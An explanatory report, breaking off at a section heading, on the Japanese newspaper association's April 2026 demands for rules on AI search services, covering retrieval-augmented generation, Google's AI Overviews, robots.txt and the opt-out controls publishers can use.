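# The Japanese newspaper association's call for rules on AI search services (April 2026)

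## What is an AI search service, and whom does the association speak for?

On 20 April 2026 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, the trade body of Japan's newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters, called on the government to regulate search services that answer questions with AI-written text. The association said that these services free-ride on news articles and that the risk of copyright infringement is growing, according to Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services*, published that day. MLex's *Japan newspaper association calls on Google to allow opt-out of news use* (2026) reports that the association singled out Google, saying it gives publishers no way to opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search.

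### From a list of links to a written answer

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that its prefecture will close two maternity wards. A resident who has heard a rumour types "which maternity wards are closing?" into a search engine.

An ordinary search engine does much of its work before the question arrives. Its crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, fetches the article soon after the newspaper puts it online. The search engine then adds the text to its index, essentially a lookup table of which words appear on which pages. When the question comes in, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them. *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, Negreiro's briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes Google's traditional role in the same three steps of crawling, indexing and ranking. The resident gets a page of links, each with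 a headline and perhaps a line or two of the article. To find out which wards will close, the resident normally has to click through to the newspaper's own site, which shows the article along with advertisements and a subscription offer.

Like an ordinary search engine, an AI search service looks up web pages, but it then writes an answer from them. Negreiro names two components, a large language model and a system that finds documents relevant to the question. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it, word by word. Engineers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it lets the model answer from today's news. The Kyushu University legal scholar Narihara (成原), in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (on the legal problems of a shared ecosystem for AI and the media), describes RAG as searching an external database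 for relevant data and feeding the results into the model.

For the resident's question it goes roughly like this. The service either has the article in an index already or fetches it live, at the moment of asking. It then has to pick out the useful passages. Many systems cut documents into short pieces and convert each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question gets a vector as well. A common measure of the match between a question *q* and a passage *d* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

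$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. A search for "maternity wards closing" can therefore find an article that speaks only of obstetric departments and discontinued services. (Services differ here, and an ordinary keyword index can do the same job less flexibly.) The service places the best passages in the model's input, together with the question and some instructions. The model writes two or three sentences naming the wards and the date, and the service usually attaches links to the pages it drew on.

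The article's path through the two kinds of search compares as follows.

| Stage | Ordinary search | AI search service |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The crawler copies the page | The same, or a fresh copy at the moment of the question |
| Storage | The index holds the page's text | The index holds it, and often a second database of passages and vectors |
| Answering | The engine ranks pages | The service copies selected passages into the model's input |
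| Display | Headline, link, a short extract | A written answer with the article's facts and sometimes its wording, with or without links |

Newspapers have let search engines copy their pages for decades because the links sent readers back. The AI service adds a copy or two, but the change that matters commercially is that the user now sees the substance of the article instead of a pointer to it (last row). In a July 2024 statement quoted by 成原, the association said that such services give away the answer instead of giving directions. In a zero-click search, the user reads the answer on the results page and visits no source site.

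Tanabe (田邉, 2025), an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, describes the same shift as one from "link" search to "summary" search in *ゼロクリックで完結する情報検索*, which is about searches that end without a click. Under link search, the sites that supplied information could earn part of their income from advertising to visitors who came from search engines. Zero-click searches existed before generative AI, since search engines already showed answers such as weather forecasts and football scores on the results page. With a language model, they can do this for almost any question, including one whose answer is available only because a reporter attended a prefectural assembly.

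An AI search service can get articles from sources other than its own crawler. Since April 2025 the news agency Kyodo has delivered its latest news to Google under contract, for use in the Gemini app's answers, as 成原 notes. Other companies specialise in collecting data and passing it on. The association raised them in 日本新聞協会's *「生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード」策定に対する意見* (2026), the slides it showed to a government panel the day after its statement. Publishers find it harder to protect their articles when an outside firm collects them, because their server records show that firm and not the company that writes the answers.

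### Training is a different use

Training means using texts to build the language model. The developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well, and then training stops. Retrieval starts afresh each time a user asks a question.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group of business-software makers, spoke at the same panel meeting. According to the minutes, 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), its representative said that a model does not retain its training texts. The representative said it retains only parameters that capture statistical features of billions of pieces of data, so nobody can trace a given output to a single web address. The group's own paper said that models do not *necessarily* keep their training data, and Okada Atsushi, a lawyer on the panel, asked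 whether tracing was truly impossible or only hard in some cases. The question was fair, since language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training texts nearly word for word.

None of this applies to retrieval. A service that prints references beside its answer must keep a record of which passage came from which page. If it deletes the maternity-ward article from its index and does not fetch it again, the next answer cannot draw on that copy, whereas removing one article's influence from a finished model is far harder. A model whose training ended in the spring also contains nothing from an article published that autumn, so a service that answers questions about this morning's news must get it from outside the model.

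A newspaper can therefore refuse training and still find its reporting in AI answers. In its English report of the April statement, Jiji Press mixed up the two uses. It wrote that the association complained of AI companies ignoring refusals of "AI training", but the statement was about search. Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026) gives a better account, reporting that AI search services fetch articles without the publishers' knowledge or against their stated wishes, and that Google does not separate its indexing for ordinary search from its indexing for AI search.

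Japanese officials also distinguish between these uses. In March 2024 a subcommittee of the government's Council for Cultural Affairs published a paper on AI and copyright. According to 成原's summary, the paper treats copying works to train a model, copying them into a vector database for RAG, and using them in the answer as separate matters. The association's slides make a similar distinction, asking companies to disclose both their training data and their stored "knowledge data", meaning the material that a RAG system searches. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which spoke for a cross-section of industry at the hearing, wanted the government to clarify whether the rules then under discussion covered RAG at all.

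### The services in Japan

Google has two AI search features. AI Overviews puts a summary, with links to its sources, above the ordinary results without the user asking for it. Google introduced it to Japanese readers in an August 2024 blog post, which 田邉 cites. AI Mode, which has worked in Japanese since September 2025, is a separate page that users choose to open to hold a conversation with the search engine.

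Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into its search engine, Bing. OpenAI's ChatGPT can search the web before it answers. The American company Perplexity built its whole product around answers with references, and three of Japan's largest newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Asahi and the Nikkei, sued it in August 2025. Yahoo! Japan also offers AI answers, but it is a special case because it is itself a major news outlet. Its owner, LY Corporation, also runs LINE News, the news service of Japan's dominant messaging app. Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026), the country page of a yearly survey of news habits in 48 markets, describes both services as mixing other publishers' news with original content.

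These services differ greatly in reach. Negreiro puts Google's share of the search market at about 90 per cent and Bing's at about 4 per cent, and cites a market analysis in which about 60 per cent of informational Google queries produced an AI Overview. None of these figures is specific to Japan, and the last depends heavily on which queries the analysts counted as informational.

The best evidence on use in Japan is the Reuters Institute's survey, an online poll with quotas for age, sex and region. In 2026 it found that people's use of old and new media had stayed largely stable over the year, except that more people were using AI chatbots, and this growth had spread from the young to those aged 35 to 54. The survey is good evidence of that trend but a poor measure of exposure to AI search, because it covers chatbots, which people seek out. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still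 read an AI Overview every day, and the association's dispute with Google is mostly about such readers.

### The association

The association dates from 23 July 1946. Its founders wanted an autonomous body to encourage freedom of speech and raise ethical standards in reporting, according to Advertising Week's profile, *Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association*. In April 2015 it had 130 members: 104 daily newspapers, 4 news agencies and 22 broadcasters. *Welcome to Pressnet*, on the English website of the association (Nihon Shinbun Kyokai), stresses that the association is independent and that its members fund and run it.

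The association speaks for a large and varied group of companies. Jiji Press' *Gender Equality Perception Gap Found in Japan News Industry* (2026) reports that the association's gender equality survey in late 2025 covered about 36,000 employees and executives of member companies. あべ (2026), who works for the association, puts the combined sales of 85 newspaper companies at 1.31 trillion yen in the 2024 financial year. The Nikkei has 1.21 million digital subscribers by the Reuters Institute's count, while most regional papers earn very little online, so a lost click does not cost them all the same amount. Magazines, web-only news sites and bloggers, whose pages the same AI services read, fall outside the membership categories in that 2015 list.

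The association has no official powers, but it has two kinds of access to public institutions. Its members' reporters cover ministries, courts and police headquarters through *kisha* clubs, press clubs attached to public institutions, and the association's editorial committee writes the clubs' guidelines. The committee conceded in Nihon Shinbun Kyokai's *Kisha Club Guidelines* (2002) that the clubs had drawn criticism. The government also asks the association for its views. The association appeared before the Cabinet Secretariat's expert panel in November 2023 and on 21 April 2026, and before another government committee in February 2025, to discuss AI and intellectual property. Its slides list statements and submissions it has made on generative AI since May 2023.

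The April 2026 hearing gives a fair idea of how much influence such an invitation brings. The association was heard respectfully, but it was one interested party among several and had no vote. It was the first of four organisations to speak about a planned code of conduct for AI companies. It mentioned its statement of the day before in a sentence or two, saying that the spread of AI search made articles harder to protect and that the government should therefore adopt a stronger code soon. One panel member, Fukui, said he shared its worry that large foreign companies would not comply. The software makers' group then told the same panel that two of the draft's three principles should be removed.

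When the government consulted on the outline of its basic plan for AI in November 2025, it allowed less than a week for comments. The association (日本新聞協会) replied in *「人工知能基本計画骨子」「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子」に対する意見* (2025) that it had to doubt whether the government meant to respect the public's opinions at all. In the same submission, the association warned that the problem of zero-click searches was getting worse and called for new legislation.

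In October 2026 the association joined SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) as an observer, as Hoshino (2026) reported in *日本新聞協会がAI利用測定標準化団体「SPUR」に加盟*, in the trade paper Bunka Tsushin. SPUR is an international group of publishers that works on standards for measuring how AI services use publishers' content.

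## What did the association say on 20 April 2026, and what did it ask for?

The association published its statement online on a Monday, under the title *AI検索サービスに関する声明* ("Statement on AI search services"). Three English-language reports cover different parts of it. Jiji Press set out the general argument, MLex concentrated on Google, and Asia News Network ran a Yomiuri Shimbun report that covered the competition charge and the proposed remedies. The Yomiuri has a stake in the dispute, as a member of the association and one of the newspapers suing Perplexity, but the three accounts are mostly consistent.

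### The argument

According to Jiji, the association began by saying that AI search services are structurally prone to collecting online content without permission. Jiji doesn't give the reasoning, but presumably it is that a service has to copy pages before it can answer from them, and nothing in the technology makes it get permission first.

The association also complained that AI companies ignore publishers' refusals or fetch articles without their knowledge, and the Yomiuri's report adds that such cases are increasing. A publisher can check some of these claims against its server records and the links under AI answers. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) had already reported that members' articles appeared among the references of AI answers even though those members had set up robots.txt, a text file that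 lists the pages named crawlers may not collect. The statement named no service and gave no count.

The association concluded from this that "there is a limit to what the rights-holder can do". This is also a factual claim, though a less precise one. The association explained its reasons more fully at a government hearing the next day.

The remaining steps concern money, and some are predictions. The Yomiuri reports the association as saying that free-riding by AI search is threatening news organisations' income. Jiji reports its warning that if free-riding disrupts the cycle of "content reproduction", media outlets will have no choice but to scale back their coverage. In a November 2025 opinion, the association used that phrase to mean the cycle in which income from news pays for the next round of reporting, not copying. With less coverage, the public would get less of the accurate information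 that the association considers essential for maintaining and developing democracy.

The predictions could be wrong even if the factual claims are right. Whether newspapers cut reporting depends on how many readers stop visiting, how much each visit was worth and where publishers choose to save money. The three reports give no figures for lost visits, lost income or closed bureaux. The association has also been making this prediction since May 2023, when it warned that uncontrolled use of news by AI could cause publishers serious financial harm. In June 2025 it said the problem could force them to scale back reporting. In April 2026 it said they would have "no choice", though it still made this conditional.

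### The demands and their addressees

| Demand | Addressed to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the copyright system, for example by making it a legal duty to respect refusals | Government | Jiji Press |
| Offer an opt-out from AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features, without loss of ordinary search listings | Google | MLex |
| Set up a system through which publishers can refuse Google's AI search | Government | Asia News Network |
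| Respond quickly to a suspected breach of the Antimonopoly Act | Government, in practice the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), which enforces the Act | Asia News Network |
| Make the use of news content by AI search services more transparent | Government | Asia News Network |
| Adopt a stronger Principle Code, and soon | Government | 内閣官房 |

The Principle Code in the last row is a planned, non-binding code of conduct on transparency and intellectual property, which the government's expert panel discussed the next day. The demand in that row comes from the association's remarks to the panel and does not appear in the news reports.

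Jiji also confuses training with search when it describes the proposed legal duty. In June 2025 the association insisted that companies obey robots.txt both when training AI and when answering users, so it almost certainly wants the duty to cover both.

The table lists the opt-out from Google's features twice because MLex reports that the association urged Google to provide one, while the Yomiuri reports that it asked the government to make sure publishers get one. Google could offer the opt-out without any new law, but the association was evidently not relying on Google to do so.

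The reports also differ on the competition charge. The Yomiuri quotes the association as saying that Google "forces us to provide its AI searches with content" through its position in the search market, and translates the suspected offence as abuse of a dominant position. MLex calls it abuse of a superior bargaining position, which is the better term. Under the Antimonopoly Act, that means using a stronger position to impose unfair terms on a trading partner that depends on it, so the newspapers' dependence on Google matters more than its market share. In both reports, the association stops short of saying that Google has broken the law.

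The JFTC had already begun a survey of this issue in December 2025. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, had proposed a remedy aimed at Google's AI search. The association drew on that proposal when it asked for a Japanese measure that would let publishers refuse the use of their content and show them how the services use it.

None of the three reports mentions a demand for payment or a call to ban AI search. The association probably wants the right to refuse first because publishers that can withhold their articles would be in a position to charge for them. But it is unclear how much a single newspaper would gain by refusing. If the regional paper that reported the closure of two maternity wards opted out, Google could still answer the resident's question using a rival paper, a local broadcaster or the prefecture's own announcement, and the resident would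 have no more reason to click than before. Refusal is effective when an article contains something nobody else has, or when many publishers refuse at once.

### Why law, technology and contracts each fall short

The expert panel had been discussing law, technology and contracts as three ways to settle disputes between AI companies and rights holders. On 21 April the association argued in one of its slides that none of the three currently works.

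The association argues against relying on the law, partly because copyright law has gaps and partly because lawsuits work poorly against AI services. These services produce text instantly and in bulk, so publishers cannot keep up by suing over one infringement at a time. Infringement is also hard to prove, because the company that runs a service holds most of the evidence of what it copied. Japanese procedure already gives litigants several ways to obtain information, some of them before a suit begins. Okada Atsushi, the lawyer on the panel, asked the association whether these had proved inadequate and, if so, why companies would disclose more under a voluntary code.

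According to minutes from the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), the association answered by citing its members' experience of suing Perplexity. It said the newspapers had needed a great deal of time and staff to collect and analyse evidence before filing, and that there were many other suspicious operators they had not been able to investigate properly. This is a fair answer to the question about cost, but it does little to answer Okada's harder question, although the association later suggested to another panel member that the government could tie subsidies to compliance.

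The legal route is even more complicated with foreign companies. Panel member Ueno pointed out that the Council for Cultural Affairs' 2024 paper on AI and copyright interprets Japanese law, which may not apply to what a company does abroad. A representative of the association agreed that this was a problem in practice. Some developers had never heard of the paper, and foreign ones in particular were unsure whether Japanese rules applied to them.

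The technical route runs mainly through robots.txt, which works by name. To shut out a crawler, a publisher has to know its user agent, the name by which it identifies itself to a website. The association listed five ways in which this fails:

- A company ignores the file.
- The same setting controls both ordinary search and AI search.
- A company does not disclose its crawler's user agent.
- A crawler passes itself off as something else.
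- A company gets the articles from another firm that has already collected them.

Newer technical tools exist, but the association saw no clear way to make them effective or standard. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since announced support for a common signal in robots.txt, as reported in ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). That signal concerns training, so it does not address the complaint about search.

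The association said contracts are difficult because a publisher cannot see how much a company uses its articles, so it hardly knows what it is selling. A company that can take the articles without permission also has little reason to sign a contract. The association also cited the gap in bargaining power between a newspaper and a giant AI company.

These complaints are all about bargaining power. A publisher gets a decent contract when it has a credible alternative, such as blocking the company or suing it. If blocking does not work and suing costs too much, the publisher has little to bargain with.

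The Business Software Alliance took nearly the opposite view at the same hearing. It said that the courts already offer effective remedies, that the Internet Engineering Task Force (which sets technical standards for the internet) is working on a clearer signal than robots.txt, and that rights holders and developers can already negotiate licences directly. Kyodo has a contract with Google, but it is unclear whether a small regional paper could get one, or on what terms.

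The association told the panel that greater transparency would help publishers by giving them evidence for court, crawler names to block and facts to use in negotiations. This is plausible for companies that hide what they do, but much less so for Google's search features, where a publisher may know exactly which crawler is visiting and the difficulty is the shared setting. The association listed ignored robots.txt files, undisclosed user agents and disguised crawlers as technical problems that disclosure should ease, but not the shared setting. That is presumably why the 20 April statement asks for a separate opt-out. Tamura, another panel member, suggested that the code itself should name the shared setting as a risk.

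Publishers are also trying to get the facts themselves. SPUR, the publishers' group that the association joined in October, is basing its work on a "Content Telemetry Standard". It now has more than 80 member organisations in 20 countries, and its new members include the *New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and the *Economist*, according to 久遠 (2026), in *パブリッシャー連合SPUR、加盟80団体超へ ニューヨーク・タイムズや日本新聞協会も参加*.

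### From training to search, 2023 to 2026

At the hearing, the association said it had been asking for protection for three years. Its concerns changed a good deal in that time.

The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association published its first statement on the subject, *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI*, on 17 May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT launched. It covered false information, personal data and copyright, and its copyright argument was mostly about training. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018, in principle lets developers copy works for training without permission, and it gives owners no opt-out. In the Japanese text, the association explained that lawmakers had reasoned that nobody reads or enjoys a work when a developer uses it to build technology, so the owner loses no income and needs no right to refuse. It said the debate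 at the time was largely about helping Japan develop its own search engine, and admitted that rights holders had not foreseen the problem either.

Its most concrete demand in May 2023 was that developers be required to disclose which news organisations' content they use. It also wanted the government to act before unauthorised use became established. In the same text, the association accepted that copyright may not cover an article, or part of one, that merely conveys facts, but argued that much of this material still deserves legal protection because newspapers spend labour and money on it. This argument became more important once AI search arrived, because AI answers often take exactly this material from articles.

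In August 2023 the association (日本新聞協会) and three bodies representing magazines, books and photographers issued a joint statement. They objected that developers were training on their works without consent or payment, and that owners got no share of the value. They also wanted a bar on training with pirated copies. By October the association had told a subcommittee on copyright that the Diet should revise the Copyright Act soon, according to Asia News Network's *Newspaper association urges copyright law revision regarding AI* (2023). It set out its general position in a paper of 30 October. Three days later it filed an opinion asking that owners at least be able to refuse training, or else that developers have to ask their permission. The association also criticized the reasoning behind Article 30-4. It argued that people use generative AI to satisfy their own intellectual and emotional wants,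 so it makes little sense to treat the training as a use that has nothing to do with enjoying the works.

AI search became the association's main subject on 17 July 2024, when Google was promoting SGE, the forerunner of AI Overviews. Takeuchi and Mashiko (2024), in *News media groups warn of ‘free riding’ by AI*, reported the free-riding charge that the association repeated in 2026. A Kyodo report, republished as Kazinform's *Japanese media say AI search infringes copyright, urge legal reform*, said the association considered that Google's and Microsoft's AI search engines probably infringe copyright and that their answers often resemble their source articles. The association asked the companies to get consent. According to The Express Tribune, it also worried that a garbled answer could damage the credibility of the newspaper whose article it drew on, and wanted companies to make sure their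 services were reliable before launching them.

Five months later, in a submission on the government's next intellectual property programme on 18 December 2024, the association widened its legal request from a revision of the Copyright Act to "new laws" suited to generative AI (The Star, *Newspaper body submits public comment to Japanese government*, 2024).

The statement of 4 June 2025 is far more technical. The association asked for several things:

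- AI companies should obey robots.txt, in training and in answering alike.
- The law should oblige everyone who collects data, including firms that only sell it on, to disclose their user agents, and rights holders should be able to look these up easily.
- There should be a standard way to block crawlers for generative AI while admitting those for ordinary search.

The association said such a separation was "almost impossible" at the time. It also complained about newer products, including "deep research" tools that analyse large numbers of articles to write an answer, and platforms that let users republish collages of articles as websites. It ended by demanding measures beyond existing frameworks such as copyright and competition law.

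That November the association issued the statement in English. Its chair, Nakamura Shiro, who also chairs the Asahi Shimbun, told foreign correspondents in Tokyo that "journalism should not tolerate freeloading" (The Japan Times, 2025). In a submission on 23 December, the association asked for content protection to be considered in the government's 2026 intellectual property plan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI*. In another on 26 January 2026, it supported the draft Principle Code but wanted the code to cover retrieval as well as training.

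### What was new in April 2026

The association had therefore made most of its April argument before. It had warned of a threat to democracy from the beginning, objected to free-riding since 2024 at the latest, and described the broken cycle of income and reporting since 2025. It had first complained about inseparable crawlers ten months earlier.

In June 2025 the association had described the crawler problem without naming a company and had looked to technical standards for a solution. In April 2026 it named Google and the two features, and described the arrangement as a suspected offence. It also wanted the authorities to use competition law quickly, although in June 2025 it had treated that law as one of the frameworks that did not go far enough. The change makes sense given that Google had since brought AI Mode to Japanese users, the JFTC had opened its survey, and the British proposal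 offered a model. A competition authority can also act under existing law, whereas the Diet would have to pass a new copyright duty.

Other complaints had become less prominent. Personal data, which had its own section in May 2023, does not appear in any of the three reports of the April statement. Neither does the July 2024 demand that companies prove their services accurate before launch.

The legal duty in Jiji's report is also a smaller request than the consent requirement that the association sought in 2024. A newspaper that does nothing would stay out of AI answers if companies needed consent, but would stay in until it objected if they only had to respect refusals. The association has not given up on consent, which it still called the proper course in June 2025. But a duty to respect refusals would be easier for a government to agree to, and the association had been pointing out since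 2023 that the European Union already lets copyright owners refuse commercial use of this kind.

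## Why can newspapers not simply block AI search?

A newspaper can block much of AI search. If a company uses a separate crawler for AI answers and obeys robots.txt, the newspaper can block that crawler with two lines in that file. In April 2026, Google had no separate crawler for AI answers, and publishers accused several other companies of ignoring robots.txt. Google has since added a switch that does much of what the association asked for, at least in theory.

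### A sample robots.txt file

Call the regional paper that reported the maternity-ward closures the Aosawa Shimbun (an invented name). It wants readers to find it through Google, but it wants no part in AI answers or AI training. In the spring of 2026 its robots.txt file might have looked like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
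Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group names a crawler by its user agent, then lists the parts of the site that crawler may not collect. A lone slash means the whole site. A crawler looks for the group with its own name, then for a catch-all group marked with an asterisk. If it finds neither, it may collect everything. This file has no catch-all group, so any crawler the paper doesn't know about may collect the whole site.

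**Googlebot** collects pages for Google Search. Here it may collect everything except the members' area. Google says that its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when crawling automatically.

**Google-Extended** is a name that newspapers can refuse to limit what Google does with copies of their pages, but it is not a separate crawler. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still fetch the pages as usual. Google says Google-Extended has no user agent of its own, so the name never appears in a newspaper's server records. Refusing it keeps the Aosawa Shimbun's articles out of the training of Google's Gemini models. It also keeps them out of "grounding", the industry's word for the retrieval step, in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for business developers.

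OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects text for training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. According to OpenAI's documentation, a site that refuses OAI-SearchBot is left out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a plain link to it may still appear. A newspaper can therefore refuse training and stay in the search answers, or allow training and refuse search.

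**PerplexityBot** gathers pages for Perplexity's answers. Perplexity says it does not use this crawler to collect training data.

OpenAI and Perplexity each have another agent, ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. The sample file doesn't list these agents, and listing them might not help much, for reasons explained below.

### One Google crawler for two kinds of search

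The maternity-ward article can still appear in an AI Overview even though the newspaper's robots.txt file blocks every AI crawler on the list. This is because Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on the index that Googlebot builds, and the newspaper allows Googlebot to crawl its site.

A newspaper could block Googlebot, Google's crawler, but Google warns that this affects all of Google Search, including every search feature and Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones. A blocked page's address can still appear in the results, because Google may find it through links on other sites, but Google can no longer read the article and so has little to match against a search. To remove a page completely, a publisher has to mark it "noindex" and let Googlebot visit, because otherwise Google can't see the mark. With either method, a newspaper stays out of the AI answers but loses most or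 all of its visitors from Google.

The Google-Extended rule does not keep newspaper articles out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google counts both as search. Its name suggests that it covers Google's AI products generally, and enough people were confused that Google clarified its documentation. Search Engine Journal quotes the guidance, which directs site owners to other tools for controlling their listings in Search. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, also says that the rule covers Gemini but not the two search features. The rule does limit the training of the models that write AI Overviews, but not what those models retrieve.

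#### The snippet controls

The association's claim that publishers had no way to refuse AI search alone was nearly right, but not quite. In Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, a January 2026 blog post, the company pointed out that its older controls over search extracts also apply to AI Overviews. A publisher sets them page by page, in a tag that readers don't see:

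```
<meta name="robots" content="nosnippet">
<meta name="robots" content="max-snippet:60">
```

The "nosnippet" tag bars Google from showing any extract from the page and from using the text as direct input to an AI Overview. But ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* notes that the tag blocks AI and regular snippets together. With the tag, the Aosawa Shimbun would keep its place in the results but show only a headline and an address, next to rivals whose listings show two lines of the story. It would presumably lose some clicks, though nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how many clicks news sites lose this way.

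The "max-snippet" tag limits the length of an excerpt, here to 60 characters. It works badly for news because reporters put the main facts first. Sixty characters of Japanese can easily hold the names of two hospitals and a closing date, which is all the resident wanted to know. A limit short enough to keep such facts out of the AI answer would also leave almost nothing in the ordinary search listing.

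So publishers could opt out of AI search and stay listed, but opting out made their listings worse. This matches the substance of the association's complaint fairly well, though not its wording.

#### The switch Google added in 2026

In February 2026 a senior Google executive told a publishing conference in London that letting sites opt out of AI Overviews was a huge engineering challenge, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google began testing an opt-out on 3 June, the day the British competition regulator ordered it to offer one. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's note that the opt-out had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August. Japanese newspapers therefore got it about four months after the association's statement.

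The control is a setting in Search Console, the site where owners manage how Google treats their pages, and is separate from robots.txt. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, a site that excludes itself is neither linked nor used as material for answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the generative AI features in Discover. Exclusion takes effect within a day or two for most content. Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

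That is close to what the association asked Google for, but several limits remain:

- Every site starts out included, so a paper that does nothing stays in.
- The switch covers neither training nor the Gemini app. A publisher has to refuse those separately, through Google-Extended.
- Google may still use the site's content to help its systems understand language on the web.
- The setting works on whole sites, not single articles. Google told the British regulator that page-level control needed more engineering, and it is due on 3 March 2027.

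The site-wide limit may be slightly less strict than it sounds. According to Google's help page, an owner can register one directory of a site separately and give it a different setting. If that works as described, the Aosawa Shimbun could exclude its investigations and leave in its weather and sports pages, provided the investigations are in a separate directory.

Deciding whether to use the switch is a harder problem. Google introduced a report showing how often a site's pages appear in its AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but Schwartz points out that it leaves out clicks and search queries. An editor might see that an article appeared in AI answers 40,000 times, but not whether this brought 4,000 readers or 40. Newspapers may also have more to lose by opting out than before. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, reported in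 July that Google was placing its Top Stories carousel, a row of current news articles, inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out of the Overview could also lose its place in Top Stories, which newspapers very much want.

| Control | Keeps an article out of AI Overviews and AI Mode? | Effect on ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Yes | Google cannot read the page; a bare address may remain |
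| noindex | Yes | The page disappears |
| nosnippet | Yes, as direct input | The listing loses its extract |
| max-snippet | Partly | The extract gets shorter |
| Google-Extended | No | None |
| Search Console switch (worldwide since August 2026) | Yes | None on ranking, according to Google |

### Companies that don't take no for an answer

The shared setting was one of the failures listed in the association's slides of 21 April. The others concern companies that a publisher can in theory refuse, and the evidence for these failures varies a lot.

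#### Ignoring the file

The robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler. It is a notice that compliant programs read before they start collecting, and other programs can ignore it. *aipref update*, a post about new standards for AI preferences, says that those standards also "have no means to force crawlers into compliance". In Japan, ignoring the file may have consequences under copyright law, but a court can deal with that only afterwards.

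The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association says that several businesses ignore robots.txt. It bases this charge on its June 2025 finding that AI answers cited members' articles despite a refusal in that file. But a citation does not show how the service obtained the article. The newspaper might have named the wrong crawler in its file, or the service might have taken the text from another company's search index or from a portal that republishes newspaper articles. The association said that most of the major domestic portals have similar settings, but an article could have come from one of the others. Because the association did not explain how it checked, an outsider can't tell which explanation fits which case.

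Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites, ran a cleaner test in the summer of 2025. It registered new domains that no search engine had listed, added robots.txt files refusing all crawlers, and asked Perplexity what was on the sites. Perplexity answered in detail. It had no older copies or portals to draw on, so the text must have come from the sites themselves. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's agent read the robots.txt file and stopped.

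#### Hidden and disguised names

The association has not said which businesses keep their crawlers' names from publishers. The government's Principle Code deals with disclosure of this kind.

The Aosawa Shimbun could partly solve this by changing its robots.txt file to refuse all crawlers by default, using the asterisk, and admit only Googlebot and a few others by name. It would then no longer need to know the name of every new AI crawler. But it would also shut out small search engines, archives and anything else useful that it forgot to list. It would still depend on crawlers obeying the file, and a company that hides its crawler's name to avoid refusals is unlikely to obey a general refusal.

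Disguised crawlers are even harder to block, because a user agent is only what the visiting program claims to be. Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it received requests from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it stood to gain from the finding, but its test is far more specific than anything the association has published about disguised crawlers.

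Such tools can refuse a crawler's connection rather than just ask it to stay away. In July 2026 Cloudflare gave all its customers controls that sort AI crawlers into search, agent and training uses, ITmedia NEWS reported. The controls depend on how well Cloudflare can recognise a visitor, which it does better than a newspaper but not perfectly. They can't separate Googlebot's visits by purpose, because Google uses the same visit for ordinary search and AI search.

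#### Data from someone else

A company that buys its text from one of the data collectors mentioned in the association's slides does not need to visit the newspaper's website. The slides do not name the collectors.

The best-known intermediary is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that maintains a huge public archive of web pages that AI companies use for training. According to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of it by April 2026. Their trade body wrote to Common Crawl urging it to honour requests to remove their content from the archive. Blocking future crawls does not remove copies already made. However, this evidence concerns AI training rather than search.

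In October 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in the United States, alleging that they took its content by copying Google's results pages. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity reproduced the post's content within hours. Perplexity said it would fight the case. If Reddit is right, a newspaper that allows Google's crawler may also be supplying other AI services through Google's results, even if its robots.txt file blocks them.

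### Is a fetch at a user's request crawling?

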